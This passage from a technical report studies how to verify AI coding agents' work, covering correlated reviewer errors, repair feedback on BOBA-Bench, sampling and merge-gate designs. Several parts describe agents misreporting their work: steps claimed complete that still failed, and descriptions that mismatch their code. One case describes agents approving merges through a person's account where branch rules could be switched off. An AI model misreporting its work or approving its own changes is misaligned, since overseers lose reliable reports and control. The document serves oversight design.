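The first term is the share of wrong submissions that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share they both miss because their errors are correlated. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong submissions, both miss 4% when their errors are independent. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. Out of 100 wrong submissions, the second reviewer then catches 8 of the 20 that the first one missed, instead of 16.

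The formula also helps explain why reviewers do badly on work that agents have submitted. An agent usually checks its work before submitting it, so the reviewer sees only the errors the agent missed. Suppose, using the same numbers, that the agent overlooks 20 of its 100 errors and fixes the rest. The reviewer misses 12 of those 20, or 60%, even though it would miss only 20% of the full 100.

### Programs that fail together

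Engineers ran into this problem long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that programs developed independently will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two universities, working without communicating with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on the same million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to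 a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing the experiment inaccurately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

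Much of the overlap came from a single mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several vendors' agents, so varying the language and agent had not prevented it.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. But a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs make. The experiment covered only one specification, with one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so the exact numbers could easily change if it were repeated.

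### Correlated errors among AI judges

AI models that judge work make many of the same errors as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

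A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

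A second judge from a different model family helps somewhat more than one from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families when labelling products for online shops. If two judges each missed 20% of wrong submissions, those correlations would mean that both miss about 12.5% if they are from the same family and 9.4% if they are from different families. Using different families would therefore catch about three more of every 100 wrong submissions, but the share missed by both would still be well above the 4% expected from independent judges.

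Neither of those tasks involves code, but the results of Shen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much two code reviewers' errors overlap. Of the 55 wrong changes, Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, both models would have accepted about 13 of the same changes. They both accepted 21, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Both models come from Anthropic, so a pair from different companies might overlap less. Labeling errors can also inflate the correlation, because when a strict test wrongly marks a good change as wrong, two reviewers that rightly accept it appear to share an error.

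Rejecting a change whenever either model objected would have caught 34 of the 55 wrong changes, compared with 29 for Opus 5.5 alone, but it would also have rejected four to six of the 35 correct changes, compared with two. Adding the second reviewer would mostly have made the review stricter, without making it much better at distinguishing wrong changes from correct ones. Youden's index would have been between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.47 for Opus 5.5 alone.

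### Reviewing one's own code

The most extreme case of overlap is a model that reviews its own work. Cuadron and Gupta found that the three strict GPT reviewers were much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of other models'. Each rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 showed smaller differences in the same direction, and the other four models showed no clear difference.

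This pattern, often called self-preference, need not involve favouritism. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, though they may have recognised a familiar style. Alternatively, a model may judge code against its own reading of the request, which its own code would tend to fit even if that reading were wrong. This would explain why the GPT models were more lenient towards their own code, whether it was correct or not. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

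Something similar may happen when a model has memorized a solution. Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official Django fixes from the bug reports alone, and it reproduced every line that mattered for 38 of 67 bugs. When it reviewed changes at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong ones for bugs whose fix it had fully reproduced, and 31% for the others. It may have compared each change with the memorized fix instead of the bug report, but those bugs may also have been harder to review.

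Using a different model from the author is a sensible precaution, but giving the reviewer better information may help more. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six reviewers received the results of a benchmark's official tests. Five of them then rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly. When Farrag instead ran the examples in the request and showed reviewers the results, their verdicts barely changed. A capable reviewer could already work out those results from the request, whereas official tests contain answers that the request may lack. For the shop, a list of correct totals from the accountant would probably improve the review more than using a second model with the same request.

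## Human review and sampling

People contribute most to acceptance when they supply information missing from both the request and the code, such as the accountant's list, or make a decision only they are authorized to make.

Human reviewers can judge whether the request was right, as with the misremembered tax rate on books, and whether the agent understood it. Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the episodes where an agent misread what a developer wanted, the developer's instructions had left out something important. The person who made the request can often recognise such a mistake quickly because they know what they meant.

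People can also try the feature. A checkout might charge the correct tax but show it so late that customers abandon their baskets. An AI model can click through the pages too, but the shop's staff know what their customers usually complain about.

Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can estimate that risk, but the decision falls to the software's owner, who bears any loss. If nobody has tested the change with gift cards, the owner might release it on a quiet Monday but not before a holiday weekend. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

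People are less good at finding ordinary coding errors, or at least they report few of them. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), comments on functional defects are rare in human reviews but make up 43% of the comments from CodeRabbit, an AI review tool.

### How people review agents' changes

Most agent-written pull requests on GitHub have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them from fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had some human involvement. In that last group, 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check.

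In projects with both kinds of author, people took part about equally often:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With any human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people, out of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that instruct an agent | 26% | 2% |

These figures cover only visible activity. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without a comment, and the human review category includes comments that just say "LGTM" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, or measure how many defects the reviewers found.

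Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. However, 40% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer can tell whether the agent understood the request, but may overlook a mistake in the request itself.

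Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

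Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex after enough good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But a comment count measures the problems reviewers report, not how closely they look. If the agents had improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. The effect is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

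Practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. This is hard to reconcile with rising approval rates, although the survey and the review records cover different people.

### Time and defects

It is unclear how long people spend on these reviews. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably spent waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

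In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some of it to an AI model. Participants looked at the code attributed to AI for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not evaluate whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

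*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants each accepted or rejected a proposed revision to a piece of code. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, while labels naming a human or an AI author had no clear effect. Small, simple changes may therefore improve human review more than author labels do.

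In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) calls the work of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating AI output the "oversight burden" and warns that it can exceed the effort AI saves. This may be true of some teams, but the column draws on only eight sources, seven of them blogs and other practitioner writing, and contains no measurements of time.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Some said they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too.

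None of these studies reports what share of defects people catch when they review agents' finished work, so a team can't assume that a human reviewer does better than the AI reviewers that accepted most of the wrong code.

### Whether the report steers the reviewer

The agent usually writes the pull request's description, so a reviewer often reads the agent's account before the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

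Larger studies can't separate the effect of a description from that of the code's quality. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to better-structured descriptions, but simpler changes or better code could explain this.

Reviewers seem to reject some badly described work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests on how well the description matched the change (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026). They flagged 406 (1.7%) as serious mismatches, and projects accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest.

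The gap overstates how well reviewers detect false descriptions. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those. Some may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, projects accepted 107 of 172, or 62%. Some of these may have contained good code with a poor description. The scoring method also missed 45% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample.

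Like an AI verifier, a human reviewer should probably form a view of the change before reading the agent's work report. A reviewer who first reads "Mixed baskets tested, all correct" may not bother to try a mixed basket. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. Reviewers can do this more independently if the agent hasn't already told them which cases matter.

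The reviewer would start with the original request, the changed files and instructions for running the program. They would list the important cases, try them and write down a provisional verdict before opening the agent's report. If a claim in the report doesn't match their notes, they would check that part again. This order can slow the review, because the report may contain explanations that make unfamiliar code much quicker to understand. A team could provide those explanations early and hold back only the claims of success.

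None of the studies above varied the order, so this advice rests on reasoning alone. A team could test it by planting faults in some changes, randomly choosing which reviewers see the report first, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

### How many changes to check

If people can't review every change properly, they can review a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The team first has to decide what counts as a defect. A wrong tax total would, but a misspelt comment in the code might not.

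Suppose a share q of all changes is defective. A random change is sound with probability 1 − q, so the chance that n random changes are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. The team wants this chance to be no more than some small number α, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the defect rate were really as high as q:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

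n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − q).

With q and α both at 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the team must review 59 changes. If it finds no defects, it can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%, provided the reviewer detects every defect. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 changes with no defects. These sample sizes don't depend on how many changes the agents produce.

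The 95% confidence level describes the sampling method. If the true error rate were 5% or more, at most one sample in 20 would contain no errors. The conclusion applies only to the work the team sampled from, and may not hold if the team switches to a new model or type of task.

Because the rule allows no defects, it often rejects good work. If only 1% of changes are defective, a sample of 59 will contain at least one defect 45% of the time. The team could instead review 93 changes and allow one defect, which supports the same conclusion and lowers the chance of rejection to 24%. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because adding changes until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation.

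### When the reviewer misses defects

If the reviewer catches only a share d of defects, a random change leads to a reported defect with probability qd, not q. The required sample becomes

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − qd).

| Reviewer's catch rate | Defect rate that 59 clean reviews can rule out | Clean reviews needed to support a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% or more | 59 |
| 80% | 6.2% or more | 74 |
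| 50% | 9.9% or more | 119 |
| 20% | 24.8% or more | 299 |

A weak reviewer can therefore make poor work look good. The 20% row is plausible, since Claude Opus 5.5 caught only 23% of the wrong submissions in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

Checking a larger sample doesn't help with errors that the reviewer misses every time, such as a wrong tax rate that the reviewer also believes is right. Repeated runs of one AI verifier have the same limitation.

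To estimate d, the team needs changes with known defects, and an ordinary sample contains too few. In Jarmak's example about AI graders, 100 typical items include only two defective ones, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with 40 defective items would give a steadier estimate, but the team would have to reweight the results before drawing conclusions about ordinary work, where defects are rarer.

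### Random samples and risky changes

Random selection is an inefficient way to find defects. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to the shop's software, and 50 of them affect tax or payments. Ten of those 50 are defective, as are 19 of the other 950. A reviewer who catches every defect in the changes they check would find ten by checking the 50 tax and payment changes, but would typically find only one or two by checking 50 at random.

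However, the team can't infer the defect rate of the other 950 changes from these ten defects. It could wrongly conclude that a fifth of all its agents' work is defective, or that the rest is fine because it looked harmless. Checking only the risky changes also can't show whether the team judged risk correctly. Reviewing a random sample of the 950 lets the team estimate their defect rate and can test its judgment of risk by turning up serious errors in changes that looked harmless. As with any independent check, the team should take the list of changes from the version-control system, not from the agents.

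Sampling can let individual serious errors through. If the team checks 59 of the 950 changes, they have a 94% chance of missing any particular error. Even if they find no defects in the sample, more than 40 of the 950 changes could be defective. That risk may be tolerable for misaligned buttons, but not for a change that could charge every customer twice.

If a single error would be unacceptable, someone has to review every change that could cause it, and sampling should be used only for the rest. This works only if the team recognises the dangerous changes, so it should sort changes by the files and systems they affect, not by the agent's description. If the random sample turns up a "spelling correction" that also altered a price, the team should add the file containing the prices to its list for full review and check earlier changes to that file.

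## When to check and what to tell the agent

An error that sampling misses can spread if later changes build on it. Suppose the owner asks for a refund feature while the shop's checkout still applies the first item's tax rate to the whole order. The agent may reuse the faulty calculation for refunds and then use those refunds in a tax report, so someone would have to fix three features instead of one.

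BOBA-Bench, the benchmark used in the experiment with ten AI reviewers, mainly measures how such errors spread. Cuadron and Gupta also used it to test how much a check after each request can recover.

### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. After every request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the chain continues even if tests fail. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

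On average, the final code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts. This figure is easy to confuse with the benchmark's other success rates:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Single requests completed, starting from code that had passed its tests | About 95% |
| Requests within a chain after which every test so far passed | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| Chains whose final code passed every test | 39–67%, average 51% |
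| Chains in which every request passed immediately and nothing broke later | 28–56%, average 40% |

The second row is much lower than the first mainly because a failure counts against every later request until the agent fixes it. Agents introduced new failures in only 8.6% of requests, but only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

Agents often broke their own earlier work. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the agent's code passed every test for the new request and broke only older behaviour, so a check has to run the earlier tests too.

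In one case, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that programmers attach to functions, to a library for command-line programs. Each decorator worked alone. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the latest commit had just added them and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them, and two no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from the earlier request failed for the rest of the chain.

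The agent's own tests and reports are little help in deciding when to check. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run lowered the chance of failing the request's hidden tests only from 8.6% to 8.3%. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found a similar problem in longer tasks, with a limit of two to four hours per step. Steps that agents reported as complete, with no shortcomings, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

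### How small failure rates add up

If an agent gets each request right with probability s, and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets n requests right in a row is

sⁿ.

Over 20 requests, a 97% success rate gives 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, and a 94% success rate gives 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29.

Those rates are close to the results for the best and worst models. In chains with no failures so far, Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 3% of requests and Claude Opus 4.8 about 6%. With the unrounded rates, the formula predicts that 56.8% of Opus 5.5's chains and 28.7% of Opus 4.8's would have no failures. The actual shares on the first attempt were 55.7% and 27.5%.

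The match is close partly because the failure rates come from the same chains. It is more informative that the rates did not fall as the chains went on. The formula also applies only to the stricter measure, in which every request has to pass immediately. More chains passed at the end than met this measure because agents sometimes repaired earlier failures, including 360 of the 1,697 first attempts that broke something.

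The models tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on the same 44 chains and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group. Switching models may therefore help little with the hardest requests.

The same arithmetic shows how much a check can help. Suppose an agent fails 6% of requests and the team fixes every failure that the check catches. If the check catches 80% of failures, 1.2% of requests fail unnoticed, and about 79% of 20-request chains contain no unnoticed failures. If it catches 23%, Claude Opus 5.5's rate as a code reviewer, only 39% of chains contain none. Without a check, 29% do.

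### Whether the author or the missing check is to blame

Other benchmarks show agents doing worse when they build on their own work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports scores of over 80% on isolated tasks but 38% in continuous development. Zeng and colleagues found that agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14% of those that followed a failed one. These results don't show whether the cause is agents writing code that is hard to build on, unnoticed mistakes, or difficult steps coming one after another.

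Cuadron and Gupta separated these explanations by giving models the same request on different starting code. The starting code was either the project developers' or the agent's own, written by retrying each earlier request until the code passed all the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate was about 1 point lower on average on the agent's verified code than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

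This comparison covers only projects that the agents could handle. Each model failed to produce suitable verified code for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects.

The researchers also had five models continue from code that contained a silent miss. The models then failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after verified work. Requests that follow a miss may be harder, so three of the models also attempted those requests starting from the developers' code.

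| Model | Failures on developers' code | Failures on code with a silent miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clearer. Old tests that were still failing can't explain them, because the researchers counted only the new request's tests. Even when the new request did not touch the code from the missed one, failure rates were 14 to 26 points higher, though these estimates are very uncertain. A team therefore can't assume that it is safe to start an unrelated request on unchecked code.

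An earlier study, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), found that whether a human or an agent wrote the code matters more. It had four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, build on human and agent code that had passed the same tests. Their success rate was lower on the agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest predictors of failure were subtle differences in how the agent code validated inputs and handled errors.

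Newer models may write code that is easier to build on, which would explain why Cuadron and Gupta found a smaller gap. But Patel and colleagues' result shows that code can pass its tests and still cause problems later. The evidence suggests that checking the code matters more than who wrote it, though authorship can still matter.

### What one message recovers

Cuadron and Gupta next tested a simple form of feedback. Whenever hidden tests failed, the agent received a message that external verification had failed and got one repair round, a chance to fix the code and resubmit before the next request.

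Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and three of the ten were small enough to be due to chance. With repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test also rose by 3 to 9 points, probably because each repair started in a new conversation where the agent had no memory of writing the code. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

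The paper's introduction gives the repair rate after this message as a tenth to a third of misses, while a later section gives it as a third to a half. Its tables show that the experiments used two different set-ups:

| Set-up | Verdict only | With the names of the failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation for the whole chain | 29–45% (five models) | 46–47% (two models, up from about 30%) |
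| A new conversation for each request and repair | 13–17% (two models) | 37–45% (the same two models) |

The later section's range roughly matches the first row. The tables don't confirm the top of the introduction's range, because most models' results for the verdict-only message were unfinished. The second row is lower partly because it counts the same failure again after each repair round that doesn't fix it.

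After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Misses that are easy to repair may also do less harm, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Restarting the conversation without the message did not help, which suggests that the agents needed the verdict.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, also found that feedback helps but often doesn't lead to a full repair. They tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a simulated user added requirements in stages. When the user also reported failures, final success rose from 52% to 64%, and the agents used 47% more tokens. But only 15% of failed stages fully recovered within two revisions. When an agent fixed one requirement, another was still unmet 21% of the time. A check should therefore run every test again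 after a repair, not just the ones that failed.

### How much to tell the agent

Telling the agent which tests failed works better than repeatedly telling it that something is wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta kept telling GPT-5.6 only that something was wrong, in one continuous conversation, the share of misses it had repaired rose from 30% after one round to 44% after three and 54% after eight. When they named the failing tests, it repaired 46% in one round. In new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% in one round when told the test names, but only 29% in four rounds without them.

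Naming the tests led agents to change more code and so break passing tests more often. They broke a passing test in 12% to 13% of these rounds, compared with 5% to 7% of rounds in which they received only the verdict.

More detail also reveals more of the hidden tests. In these experiments, the tests named in the message also determined whether a repair counted as successful, so the results can't show how often the agent fixed the underlying fault and how often it fitted its code to those tests. A separate set of final tests would have helped distinguish the two.

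Some systems tell the agent far more. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes a web development benchmark that shows the agent the expected and actual values for each failing test. That much detail suits tests that guide development, but not the hidden tests used for final acceptance.

None of these studies tested the compromise of naming only the broken requirement, such as the tax on mixed baskets. A team would have to find out for itself whether that works as well as giving the agent a list of test names.

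The team can also include in the message where the error began. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail because of a single early mistake that agents rarely catch or reverse, and that correcting the mistake depends on locating it. If the team runs the checks after every request, it knows which commit first failed and can identify that commit to the agent without revealing a test.

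### What false alarms cost

To measure the damage from false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains in which they also rejected some correct submissions at random. Each chain used one continuous conversation.

| Model | No check | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

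Occasional false alarms therefore did little harm to chain completion, but frequent ones cancelled most of the benefit. The agents almost always changed the code after a false alarm, though the changed code still passed about 98% of the time. At a 50% false-alarm rate, these unnecessary repairs used about a third of all model calls.

False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. In the completed results, agents broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains when the check rejected half of its correct work, compared with 76% without false alarms and 69% with no check.

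The strict GPT reviewers in the review experiment rejected roughly half of the correct code. A check with that many false alarms would lose most of its benefit even if it caught every error.

### How far the results apply

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small. The median project had 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain. The requests in a chain don't all depend on one another. In a typical chain, the longest series in which each request used something from an earlier one was six requests long.

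Some recorded failures may not be the agents' fault. An AI judge attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Such failures make agents look less reliable and harder to correct, because the agent may have nothing to fix. The 17% is a rough estimate because two AI judges agreed on the cause of only 55% of failures in an earlier set.

Starting a new conversation for every request may also make the chains harder. In an earlier experiment with one conversation per chain, Claude Fable 5 got every request right in 66% of chains, compared with 36% in the main experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the agent probably benefits from remembering what it built.

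The exact completion rates are therefore unlikely to carry over to a company's own software. The comparisons between checked and unchecked work are more reliable because the same requests and tests applied to both.

### Choosing when to check and when to stop

A team should check each piece of work before the next one builds on it. The hidden tests took a median of 16 to 17 seconds to run, so a similar check would add little delay. Cuadron and Gupta did not compare checking each piece with a single check at the end, but if a mistake were found only at the end, the agent would have to fix both the mistake and anything built on it.

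The verdict should go directly to the agent that did the work. If a main agent hands a task to a subagent, Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the verdict to the subagent too. They did not test this, but it prevents the main agent from leaving out or misreporting the failure. Continuing the conversation in which the agent wrote the code also makes sense, because that conversation records what it built. The accepter should receive the same verdict separately.

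The number of repair rounds needs a limit. In the experiment with repeated verdicts, each round after the fourth repaired at most another 3% of misses, and more than 40% remained after eight rounds. Successful repairs took a median of 17 to 19 model calls, while agents used a median of 73 to 78 calls on misses they never fixed. Extra rounds also increase the chance that an imperfect check will accept wrong code.

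Three rounds would be a reasonable starting limit if the agent continues the same conversation. If each round starts a new conversation, one may be enough, since three more rounds raised GPT-6.1's repair rate only from 13% to 14%. If the code still fails at the limit, the team can return to the last version that passed, so that the next request doesn't build on failing code, and ask a person to look at the problem.

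## Three verification architectures and their costs

A limit on repair rounds is useless if the agent can merge its failing code anyway. A team has to settle in advance who writes the acceptance criteria, who runs the checks and who can merge. How strict these rules need to be depends on how much harm an error could do. The three designs in the table are proposals that combine mechanisms researchers have mostly tested one at a time, so their combined performance is uncertain.

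| | Basic gate | Separate pipeline | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Changes that are cheap to undo | Ordinary production code | Code whose failure could kill someone or cause a severe loss |
| Who writes the acceptance criteria | The team, once, as standing tests and rules | The person making the request, with a tester or verifier agent, before the author starts | The outside organisation, from the underlying need and its own study of the risks |
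| Who runs the checks | A continuous integration service | A service with its own permissions, instructions and budget | The outside organisation, with its own staff and tools |
| Who can merge | The service, automatically | A merge service, once a named person has approved the exact commit | Developers can merge, but only an authority outside the delivery team can release |
| Evidence kept | Commit hash, test results and the reason for treating the change as low-risk | The request, criteria, every check run, the approval and any change to the merge rules | All of that, signed, plus every finding and a list of what nobody examined |
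| On "not established" | Repeat the check once, then pass the change to a person | Repeat the check on the same code, and block the merge until it finishes | No release, unless the authority accepts the risk in writing |

### A basic gate

The basic gate does a clean re-run, confirms that the change touches only low-risk files, and merges it. Nobody writes criteria for the individual change, so a pass means only that the change broke nothing the existing tests cover. The shop could use this gate for product descriptions, but not for the code that calculates tax.

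Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a gate of this kind in use at the web-hosting company. An AI classifier labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, security, data integrity and infrastructure count as high risk and always go to a person. An agent approves low-risk pull requests. During the trial, the company merged 671 low-risk pull requests without review and reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. Each classification costs about 5 cents, and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

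Those are the company's own figures, and a change is reverted only if somebody notices an error and decides to undo it. The classifier labelled 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could have merged without review unless they touched a protected file. It defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk, and its input includes the pull request's title and description, which an agent may have written. A stricter gate would sort changes by file path and treat anything unfamiliar as high risk.

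ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes a narrower gate for updates to outside software packages. The agent merges only small, routine updates, and only if the required checks pass and the project has tests that would catch a regression. It investigates major updates and leaves a recommendation, but people decide whether to merge them.

GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, can now fill the same role. Administrators can let its approval count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. This works as a basic gate, but AI reviewers accept too much wrong code to be the only check on anything more important.

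### A separate pipeline

The middle design adds criteria for each change and puts the checks out of the author's reach. The requester lists the cases that matter, and a tester or verifier agent turns them into hidden tests. When the author submits a commit, a separate service does a clean re-run, runs the hidden tests, audits the work report and has an AI model review the code in a fresh context. This gives the verifier rough equivalents of the technical, managerial and financial independence that IV&V requires.

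Permissions are easy to get wrong. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London fintech startup, Bashi AI, whose agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. Every change to the main version needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic dependency updates, all 263 merges into the main version over two weeks in October 2026 met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on the lead's decision, and sometimes the lead had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which, so the records can't show whether a person looked at those 71 changes.

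The agents could also switch the rule off, because the account that approved changes could edit the repository's settings. During a security clean-up shortly before those two weeks, a script removed the rule before each merge and restored it right after.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners, and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still open pull requests, comment on them and merge approved ones, but their approvals wouldn't count and they couldn't change the settings. The startup had not yet tested this. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) goes further and keeps the code for the checks in a repository that the agents can't reach.

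The team should also agree on what an approval means. One of Bashi's engineers had review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked their findings and made the decision. That engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both merged with the precondition unmet. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead.

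For each merge, the pipeline keeps the request, the criteria, the commit hash, the start and finish times of each check, and the approver's identity. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) recommends a similar bundle for riskier work, including a link from each criterion to its tests and a way to undo a change in production. That bundle also includes the agent's plan, which the pipeline should record as a claim rather than as evidence.

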